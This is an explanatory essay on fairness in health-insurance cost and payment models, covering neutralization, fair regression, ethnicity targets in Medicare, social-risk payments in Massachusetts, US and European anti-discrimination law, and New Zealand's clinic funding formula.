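The weights are the problem. If most smokers are women, the price for smokers is mostly the price for women who smoke, so a man who smokes pays partly for being statistically like a woman. The discrimination-free price replaces those weights with each group's share of all customers:

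h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)

Every customer's price is now based on the same mix of women and men, so smoking can't act as a proxy for sex in the price. According to Lindholm and colleagues, Pope and Sydnor proposed essentially the same procedure in 2011, but without formally justifying it or addressing its effect on an insurer's total income.

Their small example has 589 invented customers. Women make up 85% of the smokers but 30% of the non-smokers, and women claim more often than men. An insurer that ignores sex would expect 0.229 claims a year from each smoker and 0.176 from each non-smoker, so it would charge smokers 30% more. But women who smoke make only 13% more claims than women who don't, and for men the difference is 5%. Most of the 30% is therefore a charge for being female. The discrimination-free rates are 0.200 and 0.184, so smokers pay 9% more, which is between the figures for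 women and men.

The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. If most smokers were men, a model that ignored sex would underestimate the cost of smoking, and correcting the error would raise the price for smokers.

In a larger simulation, a neural network used a similar clue, smoking, as a stand-in for sex. Lindholm and colleagues created 100,000 health insurance customers with costs from childbirth, cancer and other illnesses, and made 80% of the smokers women. Smoking had no effect on childbirth costs, but a network trained without data on sex predicted higher childbirth costs for smokers. When the researchers trained it with that data and then averaged its predictions across the sexes, the price no longer depended on how many smokers were women.

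Here, "discrimination-free" means only that one route by which an attribute can affect a price has been removed. Lindholm and colleagues say their method isn't meant to correct past or present injustice, and it leaves legislators to decide who should subsidize whom. In the invented population, the formula of $1,500 plus $3,000 for illness helps B slightly when a payer uses it to pay health plans. But if an insurer uses it to set premiums, the average member of B pays $3,300 for care that costs $2,800, because B is sicker and the price no longer reflects the care its members fail to get.

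### Where neutralization runs into trouble

The example so far assumes that being in B lowers spending by the same $1,000 for everyone. Suppose instead that poor access lowers spending by $500 for healthy members of B and by $1,500 for ill ones. Illness then adds $3,000 to spending in A but only $2,000 in B. If payments are set at the average of the two groups, a plan receives $1,750 for each healthy member and $4,250 for each ill one. It loses $500 more on an ill member of A than on a healthy one, but makes $500 more on an ill member of B than on a healthy one.

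No formula that ignores group membership can fix both errors, because removing the incentive requires an illness payment of $3,000 in A and $2,000 in B. Schokkaert and Van de Voorde (2007), in *Direct versus indirect standardization in risk adjustment*, take a general version of this result from the theory of fair distribution. Unless the effects of the two kinds of variable on cost add together, a payer can't both pay the same for equally healthy people and remove every reason to prefer healthy people. Their earlier work on Belgian data found that such interactions can be large enough to matter. They may well matter for ethnicity too, since people who need more care can miss more of it.

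Total payments also no longer match total spending. In this second example, payments average $3,000 but spending averages $2,950. Lindholm and colleagues offer three corrections. The payer can take $50 off each payment, cut all payments by the same percentage, or change the mix used in the average. Giving B a weight of 55% instead of 50% lowers the payments to $1,725 and $4,175, which balances the budget. In their simulation, the gap was only about 0.2% of total costs.

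To average over women and men, a model has to predict what each kind of person would cost as either sex. It can't learn this from data when only one sex has a characteristic. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a degree from a girls' college, and pregnancy is a more obvious one in claims data. The analyst has to drop such a variable or assume a cost for the other sex that can't be checked against data.

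Neutralization also fails if the model uses past spending, which matters most when a health system chooses patients for extra care. Neutralization removes only the part of a spending gap that the marker's coefficient captures. In the invented population, last year's bill already captures the whole gap between the groups, so the marker's coefficient is zero and neutralizing it changes nothing.

Finally, an insurer needs its customers' protected attributes to fit the model, though not to quote a price. Customers may find questions about religion or sexual orientation intrusive, and may not answer truthfully. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, reduce the problem by training one neural network to predict both what each customer would cost as a member of each group and, when the record doesn't show it,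 which group the customer belongs to. On simulated data with many missing records, this worked much better than training only on customers whose group was known. Others have since extended the method. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) handles several protected attributes at once, and work described in *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) separates the different causal routes by which an attribute affects costs.

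### Making the errors come out right for a group

Neutralization can leave a group with too little money because it doesn't take the group's average error into account. Fair regression targets that error. Zink and Rose (2020), in *Fair regression for health care spending*, studied people with mental health or substance use disorders because American payment formulas were known to underpay for them. Their sample was 100,000 privately insured adults, with diagnoses from 2015 and spending from 2016. About 13.8% had such a diagnosis, but the disease categories in the formula would have identified only 2.6%. Most of the group therefore had no indicator for these disorders in the formula, so nothing forced the group's errors to average to zero.

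The simplest fair regression minimizes squared errors as usual, but only considers coefficients that get the group's average right. With y for actual spending, ŷ for predicted spending and n for the number of people in the group:

minimize Σ(y − ŷ)² over everyone, subject to (1/n) Σŷ = (1/n) Σy over the group

The alternative is a penalty, which discourages underpayment without forbidding it:

minimize Σ(y − ŷ)² over everyone + λ × (1/n) Σ(y − ŷ) over the group

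The number λ sets how much weight the group's shortfall gets. At zero, the result is the ordinary regression. Zink and Rose tried these and several related methods on data that they had not used for fitting:

| Method | R² | Net compensation, group | Net compensation, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 12.9% | −$1,872 | $293 |
| Penalty on the difference between the two averages | 12.8% | −$1,208 | $188 |
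| Partial constraint | 12.6% | −$411 | $62 |
| Penalty on the group's shortfall | 12.5% | −$232 | $34 |
| Full constraint | 12.4% | −$46 | $4 |

The full constraint removed 98% of the underpayment, and R² fell by half a percentage point, or 4% of its original value. An underpayment of $46 remained because the constraint holds exactly only in the data used to fit the model.

Penalties need more care because the shortfall in the second formula isn't squared. Once a group is overpaid, the term turns negative, and overpaying the group further lowers the total that the regression minimizes. Doubling λ from the best value that Zink and Rose tried made the formula overpay for the group, and tripling it cut R² to 9%. But in simulations where the regression had the wrong form, the penalty did better than the full constraint, which often did badly.

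Payments can be correct on average for a group and still be wrong for people within it. The constraint can only change payments through the variables in the formula, so it raised the payments for the listed mental illnesses, including a 180% increase for schizophrenia. A plan probably gets too much for some patients with those illnesses and still too little for people whose disorders the formula doesn't list.

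### Finding the groups that nobody named

Fair regression only helps groups that somebody has thought of. Zink and Rose (2021) searched for the others automatically in *Identifying undercompensated groups defined by multiple attributes in risk adjustment*. They fitted the payment formula for the Affordable Care Act exchanges and calculated its error for each person. Then they grew 1,000 decision trees to predict the errors from age, sex and twelve chronic conditions. Each tree splits people repeatedly, so every final branch is a group, such as people with heart disease and asthma but no cancer. They used data on a million people a year for three years, and kept the groups that appeared in at least 1% of the trees in every year.

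Groups with several chronic conditions were underpaid by $10,000 to $29,600 per person on average. The largest overpayments were below $1,000 and went to people with no chronic conditions. For people with asthma, heart disease and a mental health or substance use disorder, the shortfall was about $12,000, more than the average shortfalls for the three conditions added together. Sex rarely defined the groups.

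In Medicare, the same search found no group that the formula consistently underpaid or overpaid. This suggests that errors by age, sex and common illness are smaller in Medicare than on the exchanges. The trees couldn't split on ethnicity, so the search might have missed differences between ethnic groups. An analyst could add ethnicity where the data exist.

### Raising Medicare payments for four ethnic groups

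Reitsma and colleagues applied fair regression to ethnicity. Under their copy of Medicare's formula, fitted to data from 4.4 million people, payments for Asian, Black and Hispanic beneficiaries already exceed actual spending. A constraint that set the errors for these groups to zero would therefore cut their payments, just as an ethnicity marker would. The researchers chose targets above zero instead.

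The first method of setting targets fits a regression to White beneficiaries only, using age, sex, county, disability and the number of diagnosed conditions. It then uses the regression to predict what members of the other groups would spend if they used care as White beneficiaries do. The second, cruder method adds 5% of average spending, or $417, for every member of the four groups, because Medicare pays a bonus of that size to plans with high quality ratings. The table shows net compensation now and under each set of targets.

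| | Now | If they spent like White beneficiaries | With an extra 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | −$448 | −$148 | −$31 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $1,513 | $2,117 | $1,930 |
| Black | $691 | $1,209 | $1,108 |
| Hispanic | $1,088 | $1,601 | $1,505 |

The targets are debatable. Both leave plans losing money on American Indian and Alaska Native members, who have the highest average spending, while the first method gives the largest increase to the Asian group, which has the lowest death rate of the four. The regression on White beneficiaries also counts every diagnosis equally, whether it is heart failure or a much milder condition. If a group's conditions are cheaper to treat than average, its target will be too high. The target may also be too low, because, as Reitsma and colleagues point out, undiagnosed illness makes a group look healthier than it is.

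They tried two ways of reaching the targets. The constrained regression refits the formula under conditions that fix the net compensation of all four groups and keep total payments the same. The other method, which they call postprocessing, leaves the formula unchanged but adds a flat amount to the prediction for each member of the four groups and subtracts a flat amount from the prediction for each White member. For the first set of targets, the subtraction is about $68 a person.

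Neither method changed accuracy much. R² was 12.7% for the original formula, 12.6% for the constrained regression with the first set of targets, and 12.7% for the other three combinations. Mean absolute error rose by at most $21, from $8,359. The result held in two other pairs of years.

This is good news for a payer that wants to use such targets, but it doesn't show whether the targets are right, because a change of this size in a small group's payments barely affects R².

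### Why the two methods pay different people

A flat adjustment changes payments based on a person's ethnicity, while a constraint changes payments for the illnesses that are common in the group. In the invented population, leaving ethnicity out gives group B a net compensation of $480. Suppose a payer wants to raise this to $600 without spending more in total.

| | Ethnicity left out | Flat adjustment | Constrained regression |
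|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy member of A | $1,600 | $1,480 | $1,000 |
| Ill member of A | $4,400 | $4,280 | $5,000 |
| Healthy member of B | $1,600 | $1,720 | $1,000 |
| Ill member of B | $4,400 | $4,520 | $5,000 |
| Average for B | $3,280 | $3,400 | $3,400 |

The flat adjustment adds $120 for each member of B and takes $120 from each member of A. The constrained regression can move money between the groups only by changing the payment for illness. Illness is more common in B, so raising that payment and lowering the base amount moves money to B on average, but it also benefits ill members of A and leaves healthy members of B with less.

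With so few inputs, the formula can meet the constraint only by making large changes to its payments. Raising the average payment for members of B by another $100 would require paying another $1,000 for illness, and R² has already fallen to 72.7%, compared with 83.2% for the flat adjustment. A target of $500 would have produced exactly the neutralized formula. If the payer required a net compensation of zero for B, the formula would have to pay $4,000 for healthy people and $2,000 for ill ones.

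The changes are smaller in Medicare's formula because they are spread over 86 disease categories and thousands of counties. For half of the conditions, the change in payment was between a $68 cut and a $30 increase. Payments rose mainly for conditions that are more common in the four groups than in the whole population, so people with those conditions gained even if their ethnic group had no target. Across ethnic groups, the constrained regression also generally sent more money than the flat adjustment to counties with more poverty and other social disadvantages.

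Reitsma and colleagues see this wider reach as an advantage, and for sick patients it probably is. A flat supplement would not change plans' incentive to prefer healthier Black patients to sicker ones, whereas a constraint can shift money toward the sicker ones. But a constraint is an imprecise way to direct money to a particular group, because much of the extra money for a disease goes to White patients who have it. The 42% of people with no listed condition can gain only through their age, sex, disability status or county.

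To pay a flat supplement, Medicare would also have to know the ethnicity of every member of every plan, and a wrong code would lead to a wrong payment. The constrained regression needs ethnicity only in the data used to fit it. The resulting formula assigns dollar amounts to age, sex and illness, so Medicare could apply it without knowing a member's ethnicity. Misclassified records would still distort the targets, but a plan would receive the same amount for any two people with the same age, sex and illnesses. This difference may also matter legally, since only the flat supplement would pay different amounts for people who differ only in ethnicity.

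### Massachusetts pays for housing problems, not for race

Massachusetts Medicaid openly uses social factors to set payments, but uses ethnicity only to check the results. *Paying for Medical and Social Complexity in Massachusetts Medicaid* describes three versions of its model, tested on 1.3 million members under 65. The newest includes age, sex, disability, diagnoses and prescriptions. It also includes housing problems (a record of homelessness, or three or more addresses in a year), rural residence and a score for the neighborhood's economic stress.

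The model's designers took some steps to keep low past spending from lowering payments. The neighborhood score raises the payment for a stressed area but doesn't lower it for a prosperous one. The designers also valued every service at a standard price, so that payments wouldn't be higher for patients of expensive hospitals, who tend to be richer. If a social disadvantage ever has a negative coefficient, they recommend replacing it with a positive one, because the negative coefficient would almost certainly reflect too little care rather than less need.

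Social problems add more to the payment for sicker people. For a homeless member with opioid addiction and a medical risk score of 4, where 1 is average, housing and behavioral problems together add roughly $2,000 a year. Homeless members' actual spending was 20% above the prediction in the first version of the model, and is 1% below it in the newest version.

The newest version has an R² of 60.3%, up from 51.5%. Most of the gain came from better diagnosis scores and the new prescription score, not from social data. (The model uses diagnoses from the same year as the spending, which is much easier than predicting the next year, so the figure isn't comparable with Medicare's.)

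Among the roughly 60% of members with a recorded ethnicity, the predictions were about $215 a year too high for Black members, $200 too low for White members and $60 too low for Hispanic members. The overpayment for Black members had been about $330 in the two older versions. Better prediction brought payments for Black members closer to their past spending, which reduced this unintended overpayment. An audit can reveal such a change but, unlike a constraint, doesn't prevent it.

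### Who chooses the target?

Critics can reasonably object that fair regression replaces a statistical result with one chosen politically. An ordinary regression at least follows a fixed rule, whereas $417 is the size of a bonus that Medicare happens to pay for something else. Once targets are negotiable, groups will lobby for them. Zink and Rose worry that this would favor large groups with well-funded advocates, while underpayment of less visible groups goes unnoticed. They also warn that helping one group can hurt another, and that nobody has worked out how to balance many groups at once.

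But the ordinary regression has targets too. It sets net compensation to zero for every group with its own indicator and leaves it unconstrained for everyone else. The resulting overpayments and underpayments are harder to argue about because nobody chose them, but that doesn't make them fairer. *Acceptable costs and risk adjustment* (Schokkaert, Beck and colleagues, 2006) makes a similar point about the formulas of Belgium, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland. A payer has to make ethical trade-offs when deciding which differences in cost are acceptable, and so which variables may affect payments.

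The objection has more force when there is no good evidence for a target. The Netherlands uses a constrained regression to match payments for people with several chronic illnesses to what their care costs, which is easy to measure and hard to dispute. For an ethnic group that gets too little care, the right amount is what its members would cost if they got the care they need, and claims data don't record that. Health surveys and blood tests could narrow the range of plausible amounts. Reitsma and colleagues call their targets a test of the method and want wide consultation before anyone uses such numbers for real payments. They also want a system to ensure that plans spend the extra money on the causes of the disparities, which a formula can't guarantee.

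## What does the law allow, and is the data still collected?

American law makes it risky to use ethnicity in a cost model, even to help people who get too little care. A model that ignores ethnicity but harms the same people is much harder to challenge, especially since July 2026, when the federal health department stopped treating unintended racial harm as a violation of its main rules on race. The law restricts the use of age and sex less tightly. Medicare has stopped asking for race and ethnicity on several forms, which will make some racial harm harder to detect.

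### Intent and effect

Intentional discrimination means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, even without hostility. Under a disparate-impact rule, a practice that looks neutral can also be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without enough justification. CHLPI (2025), a health law center at Harvard, traces this rule to a 1971 Supreme Court decision about employment. In healthcare, people have used it mainly under disability law.

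A disparate-impact case typically has three steps. The plaintiff shows that a practice hurts one group more than others, and the defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate need. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet the need with less harm.

Suppose a hospital chooses patients from two groups, A and B, for extra care. One model ranks the patients by past spending, and every place goes to members of A. Another ranks them by recorded illness but adds points for members of B, because doctors often miss illnesses in that group.

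| | Ban on intentional discrimination | Ban on disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks by past spending, ignores ethnicity | Lawful, unless the hospital chose it in order to exclude B | Members of B can challenge it |
| Ranks by illness, adds points for B | Unlawful, unless it passes strict scrutiny | Members of B have no complaint |

The hospital would have trouble defending a model of total costs in a disparate-impact case, because a plaintiff could point to the kind of alternative such a case requires. Obermeyer's team found that a model of avoidable costs served a hospital's financial interests better and also selected more Black patients.

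The Department of Justice (2025) describes strict scrutiny as allowing the use of race only when it is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. Wanting to help a racial group is not enough to meet this test. The test applies to hospitals and state Medicaid agencies through Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. Medicare is a federal program, so the test applies to it directly under the Constitution.

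An ethnicity factor in Medicare's payment formula would therefore face strict scrutiny whether it raised or lowered payments. Overall accuracy would be a weak defense because the factor would raise R² by about a hundredth of a percentage point. A supplement for underserved groups has a more serious purpose, but the government would have to explain why it couldn't reach the same patients through health surveys or extra money for poor areas.

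The constitutional tests for using age and sex are easier to pass than the test for using ethnicity. A government that treats women and men differently has to show that doing so substantially serves an important aim. A government that treats people differently by age needs only a rational reason. Medicare can therefore defend its 24 age-and-sex cells much more easily than it could defend an ethnicity factor.

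It is less clear how a court would treat the constrained regression described earlier. Its payments don't depend on anyone's own ethnicity, but its constraints refer to ethnic groups. Even a neutral rule can count as intentional discrimination if a government adopts it for a discriminatory purpose.

### The rule on patient care tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money or that federal agencies run. *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), applies this ban to algorithms. The relevant provision, 45 CFR 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool that supports clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to a neural network.

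Since May 2025, hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, sex, age or another protected attribute as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. For example, a hospital that still uses the race-adjusted kidney equation can switch to the newer one. What is reasonable depends partly on an organization's size and resources.

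Some commenters wanted HHS to require particular remedies. One suggestion was to neutralize a protected input by giving everyone the value of the largest group in the training data, which resembles treating everyone as a member of that group. HHS declined to require any specific method.

Under the rule, HHS calls race "highly suspect" as an input, but expects using age to have a sound clinical purpose more often. An organization may be able to meet its duty on age by showing that good evidence supports using it. The federal law on age discrimination also allows distinctions by age that a program needs for its normal operation.

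Whether the provision applies to a cost model depends on the model's purpose. A model that selects patients for extra care very probably falls under it, and HHS cites the study by Obermeyer's team when it discusses tools that affect whole populations of patients. A payment formula probably doesn't, because it sets how much a plan is paid, not which treatment a doctor chooses. HHS excludes billing and administrative tools that are unrelated to clinical decisions. It also asked the public whether to extend the provision to tools that insurers use to calculate amounts owed, which suggests that the provision doesn't already cover them.

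The boundary isn't entirely clear, because HHS also mentions evidence that risk adjustment affects how hospital systems treat patients in different areas. The provision probably doesn't cover a model that only sets premiums either. However, Section 1557's general ban on discrimination still applies to insurers that receive federal money, and separate rules limit the use of age and sex in premiums.

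The duty to look for risky tools depends on their inputs, which is a weakness. The tool that Obermeyer's team studied used age and sex but not race. A hospital would have to identify it because it used age and sex, although the serious harm was to Black patients. If the developer removed age and sex, the hospital would no longer have to look for the tool, but ranking patients by cost would still put sicker Black patients below healthier White ones.

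HHS says the ban on discrimination also covers proxies, but it doesn't require organizations to find every tool that uses them, because there are too many possible proxies. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP), an advocacy group, argues in *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* that the duty should cover every tool, because an organization might otherwise delete the protected input and leave the harm in place. The evidence on cost models supports NHeLP, though checking every tool would be a heavy burden for a small clinic. A reasonable compromise would be to check any tool that predicts spending but is used to judge need.

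### Is the rule in force, and does anyone enforce it?

Most of the 2024 rule is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts that treated gender identity discrimination as sex discrimination (*Tennessee v. Kennedy*). The ruling did not affect the provision on patient care tools, which is not among the voided sections listed in HHS's Federal Register notice. HHS (2026) announced in June that the core protections remained in effect.

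The ruling matters most for transgender patients. A screening tool might stop reminding a transgender man about cervical cancer tests once his record lists him as male. The ban on sex discrimination still applies to the tool, but HHS can't use the voided provisions to treat the error as discrimination based on gender identity.

The provision on tools is in force, but HHS's notice doesn't mention any case brought under it. HHS said in 2024 that it would investigate complaints one by one and carry out some reviews of its own. But it decided not to make organizations tell patients which tools they use, partly because of the cost, and patients who don't know that a model ranked them are unlikely to complain about their rank.

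Complaints can change policy when people know what to object to. During the pandemic, HHS investigated state guidelines for rationing hospital care, and six states revised theirs to prevent discrimination. Those guidelines were public, but many care management models are commercial products.

### The end of disparate impact under Title VI

In July 2026, HHS removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations, effective immediately. The Department of Justice had done the same in December 2025, following an order from President Trump. HHS can still act against intentional discrimination, and says it will consider statistical disparities as part of the evidence of intent.

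According to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, HHS deleted provisions that had banned running a program in ways that had a discriminatory effect. It also deleted a provision that had allowed organizations to give special consideration to race when trying to reach groups that a program was not serving adequately. Members of B therefore lose a way to challenge the model in the table that ranks by past spending, and the hospital loses a regulation it could have cited to defend the model that adds points for B.

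The government argues that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, so an agency can't use regulations to prohibit more. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court also read the statute as prohibiting only intentional discrimination, but it assumed without deciding that the disparate-impact regulations were valid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Rights at School*, it remained uncertain how much agencies could do under their separate power to write rules.

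Writing about the Justice Department's rule, health law professor Sara Rosenbaum (2026) calls the government's reading of the statute a misrepresentation. She points out that the statute simply uses the word "discrimination". Officials who wrote the first regulations in 1964, soon after Congress passed the law, took the word to include harmful effects. This is good evidence of how people understood the law at the time. But the Supreme Court has already rejected her reading of what the statute itself prohibits, so the better legal argument for the old regulations was that agencies had the power to prohibit more than the statute does.

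The practical argument against disparate-impact rules is that they make organizations count people by race and then adjust decisions until the numbers look right. Paula Stannard, who heads HHS's civil rights office, said HHS would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The Department of Justice adds that an organization may not know about a disparity until it pays for an investigation.

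Cost models are a poor example of this problem. The maker of the care management tool corrected most of its bias by changing what the model predicted for everyone. The model didn't use race as an input, so no patient gained or lost a place in the program because of their recorded race. The company did need data on race to find the bias and check the correction, and the government might still regard that as too much attention to race.

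Rosenbaum's practical argument is that racially neutral decisions about how to run a health program can still do serious harm. The care management tool is a clear example, since nobody seems to have intended to pass over sicker Black patients. If the law banned only intentional discrimination, the hospital would probably have had no duty to change the tool.

HHS's change has a limited immediate effect because *Sandoval* had already stopped individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI. Only the government could still enforce the regulations, and it will no longer do so. *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?*, another Congressional Research Service guide, lists other laws that allow disparate-impact claims, including those on housing, lending and disability.

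For health algorithms, the most important open question is whether Section 1557 still prohibits unintended racial harm. Rosenbaum regards disparate impact as a core feature of the law, and CHLPI reports that plaintiffs have begun to use the law this way. But Section 1557 takes its protected attributes and means of enforcement from older laws, and for race, that law is Title VI. If courts decide that "discrimination" by race means only what it means under Title VI, the duty to reduce the risk of discrimination would require little of a hospital whose tool ignores race. The administration's stated policy is to eliminate disparate-impact liability wherever it can, so it is unlikely to argue for the broader meaning.

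### Colorado and the European Union

Since 2021, Colorado law has barred insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that have the effect of unfairly discriminating by race, sex and several other attributes, not including age. The state's rules on how insurers must oversee such models applied to life insurance first, and in October 2025 the state extended them to car and health insurance.

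Under the Colorado law, a worse result for a protected group is unfair only if it goes beyond what the insurer can justify by a reasonable link to its business, including its losses and costs. This test suits premiums, where the concern is that a group will pay more than its costs justify. It protects members less when an insurer uses predicted spending to choose who gets extra care. If spending on a group is too low for its needs, accurate cost data would seem to support a model that harms the group.

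The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if insurers use them to assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A formula that divides money between insurers does neither, so it probably falls outside this category. Most duties on high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

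European data protection law severely restricts the use of data on ethnicity, which could prevent developers from checking a model for ethnic bias. The Act therefore lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do, provided that they limit access to it and delete it afterward. American rules largely don't address this problem. Developers don't need the exception to test for errors by age or sex, which don't have the same special protection. Even with the exception, they may still lack data on ethnicity, because several European countries, including France and Germany, rarely record it in official statistics.

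### Medicare's missing forms

A payer can leave ethnicity out of a model and still record it. Analysts need those records to fit a model using neutralization or fair regression, and to calculate an ethnic group's net compensation. Without them, a payer could not have known that Medicare's formula overpredicts spending for Black beneficiaries and underpredicts it for Native Americans.

In July 2025, CMS stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several federal forms, including the one that records the start of treatment for kidney failure, according to Brown University (2026). Medicare has used the race and ethnicity data from that form to calculate how many deaths to expect at each dialysis center. In the study mentioned earlier, researchers led by Kalli Koukounas Green at Brown simulated the loss of this data using records from 6,895 centers from 2017 to 2020.

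An invented example shows why removing race changes a dialysis center's rating. Suppose 14% of Black dialysis patients and 20% of other patients die in a year. A third of all patients are Black, so the overall death rate is 18%. A center has 75 Black patients and 25 others, and 17 of the 100 die.

| | Expected deaths | Actual deaths ÷ expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with race | 15.5 | 1.10 |
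| Formula without race | 18.0 | 0.94 |

The center has 10% more deaths than expected when the formula includes race, and 6% fewer when it doesn't. Leaving ethnicity out of Medicare's payment formula similarly raises predicted costs for groups whose actual costs are lower than average.

When the researchers removed race and ethnicity in the simulation, 27% of the centers with the highest shares of Black patients moved into a better category. Nearly 22% of the centers with the most socially disadvantaged patients also moved into a better category, while about 15% of those with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse category.

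These changes nearly closed the gap in ratings, but they don't show that the ratings became fairer. If Black patients survive longer on dialysis for reasons unrelated to a center's care, the formula without race gives centers with many Black patients credit they haven't earned. It could also hide poor care at those centers, because it compares their Black patients with a standard based mostly on patients who die at higher rates. Brown University quotes Green's concern that patients may choose a center for its better rating without knowing that only the model changed. But a worse rating can drive patients away from a center that serves a disadvantaged area, and the study doesn't measure how often either happens.

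Medicare might not drop the two variables, as the simulation did. It hasn't said how it will calculate future ratings, and it might be able to get the information elsewhere. The change to the forms also doesn't immediately end audits of the payment formula, because Medicare's enrollment records have long taken race mainly from Social Security data.

A survey could replace some of the lost data, but it would have to be very large. In the Medicare sample that Reitsma and colleagues used, the formula's errors had a standard deviation of about $17,400. If the errors vary as much among Black beneficiaries, the 95% margin of error for their average would be:

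1.96 × $17,400 ÷ √n

The margin of error is about $69 with the 244,408 Black beneficiaries in that sample. With a survey of 5,000 Black respondents, it would be about $480, too wide to show whether an overpayment of $376 was real. Reducing the margin to $200 would take about 29,000 Black respondents, and each smaller group would need a similar number.

### Guessed and late ethnicity

When analysts lack self-reported data on ethnicity, they often estimate it from names and addresses. Colorado's insurance regulator proposed this in a 2023 draft rule on testing life insurers' models. The method avoids asking customers an intrusive question, but errors in the estimates can make a model look fairer than it is.

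Suppose an auditor checks the payment formula that leaves ethnicity out, under which A has a net compensation of −$480 and B of $480. The auditor guesses each person's group and is right 80% of the time, with mistakes that have nothing to do with spending. Of the people labeled B, 80% really belong to B and 20% belong to A, so their average is:

0.8 × $480 − 0.2 × $480 = $288

The audit finds only 60% of the true error. An auditor who knows how often the guesses are wrong can easily correct for this. Real mistakes are harder to correct for because they do depend on spending. A method that uses addresses will mostly identify members of B who live in mostly-B areas. If those areas have the fewest clinics, the people it labels B will have unusually low spending, and the audit could overstate the error instead.

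Ethnicity is also sometimes recorded too late for an audit to use. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied the records of more than 5 million patients at over 1,000 American primary care practices. Many patients' race or ethnicity was missing at first and added later. Because every update was dated, the researchers could compare what an auditor would have found at the time with the results from the completed records.

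The delays were common and varied by race. At individual practices, the measured share of a group with some health outcome was often wrong by 10 percentage points or more. For example, suppose a practice has 100 patients from group B, of whom 60 are ill. The ill patients visit often, so the practice has recorded the ethnicity of all 60, but of only 20 of the 40 healthy ones. An audit based on these records would put the group's illness rate at 75% (60 of 80), which is 15 points too high.

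Gosciak and colleagues found that a widely used method of estimating the missing entries from names and addresses was fairly accurate about individuals but didn't significantly reduce the errors across all the outcomes they studied. This can happen when a method is right about most people but wrong about those whose records are late.

These errors matter more when money depends on the audit. Michigan's Medicaid program links payments and bonuses to reductions in racial gaps on five measures, including diabetes testing and care after childbirth. If a health plan's records become more complete during the year, the gap can appear to shrink or grow even though nobody's care has changed. An auditor can reduce this risk by waiting for more complete records, or by recalculating the gap later and correcting the payment.

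## Why did New Zealand leave ethnicity out of its formula for funding clinics?

New Zealand's government left ethnicity out of its new formula for paying general practices, although its officials had advised including it. The papers it has released don't give a reason. The omission fits its wider policy of allocating public services by need, not race, and the health minister argues that basing payments on illness, deprivation and rurality will direct money to the patients who need it most. The officials' figures suggest that these factors account for most, but not all, of the difference in how much ethnic groups use clinics. Including ethnicity would have raised payments for Māori and Pacific patients overall, whereas adding it to Medicare's formula would cut payments for most minority groups.

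### Putting a price on a clinic's time

New Zealand has paid general practices by capitation since 2002. The payments totalled $915.7 million in 2024/25 (amounts in this section are in New Zealand dollars). Many patients also pay a fee when they visit. Until 2026, the payment depended almost entirely on a patient's age and sex, with weights based on how people used clinics in the late 1990s. The age bands were so wide that a clinic received the same amount for a 65-year-old as for a 90-year-old.

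The consultancy Sapere reviewed the formula for the government in 2022 and 2024. According to the Otago Daily Times' *GP funding package* (2026), Sapere's first review recommended using age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and illness in the formula, and estimated that practices with many high-need patients needed 34% to 231% more capitation funding.

Officials sent the health minister a draft of the second review with the Ministry of Health's *The Sapere report and re-weighting primary care capitation funding* (2024). Under capitation, there is no bill for each visit, so Sapere estimated costs from clinicians' time. It used 2023 appointment records from 469 practices, valued the time at standard salaries for doctors and nurses, and added up the cost for each patient. Doctors also spend time on test results, prescriptions and other work without the patient present. Clinics rarely record which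 patient this work is for, so Sapere assumed 8.4 minutes of it for every 15-minute consultation with a doctor and spread it evenly across patients.

The data covered 2,481,605 people, including enrolled patients who hadn't visited their clinic that year. Sapere fitted a regression that predicted each person's cost from six characteristics. Age and sex were already in the formula. The four new ones were the deprivation of the person's neighborhood, its remoteness, an illness score based on the medicines pharmacies had dispensed to them, and ethnicity. Sapere used only two ethnic groups. One combined European and Asian patients, and the other combined everyone else, including Māori and Pacific patients and those from Africa and the Middle East.

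The model's R² was 8.6% with only age and sex (after a small correction for the number of inputs) and 10.9% with all six characteristics. Sapere didn't test how much of the increase came from ethnicity.

The weights are more informative. A weight of 1.10 means a patient costs 10% more than average. The table shows the lowest and highest average weight for each characteristic.

| Characteristic | Lowest average weight | Highest average weight |
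|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.49 (5 to 14) | 1.53 (80 and over) |
| Remoteness | 0.88 (cities and nearby rural areas) | 1.20 (most remote areas) |
| Illness score | 0.88 (lowest scores) | 1.19 (highest scores) |
| Sex | 0.96 (male) | 1.04 (female) |
| Deprivation | 0.98 (least deprived areas) | 1.05 (most deprived areas) |
| Ethnicity | 0.97 (European and Asian) | 1.03 (Māori, Pacific and other) |

Ethnicity made the smallest difference, but that can't explain why the government dropped it, because sex and deprivation made only slightly larger differences and the government kept both. The gap between women and men came mainly from the teenage and childbearing years, and the gap between the ethnic groups came from people aged 25 and over.

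### Higher use in spite of the barriers

Māori and Pacific patients used more clinic time than European and Asian patients of the same age and sex, with similar illness scores and in similar places. The ethnicity effect in Medicare is in the opposite direction.

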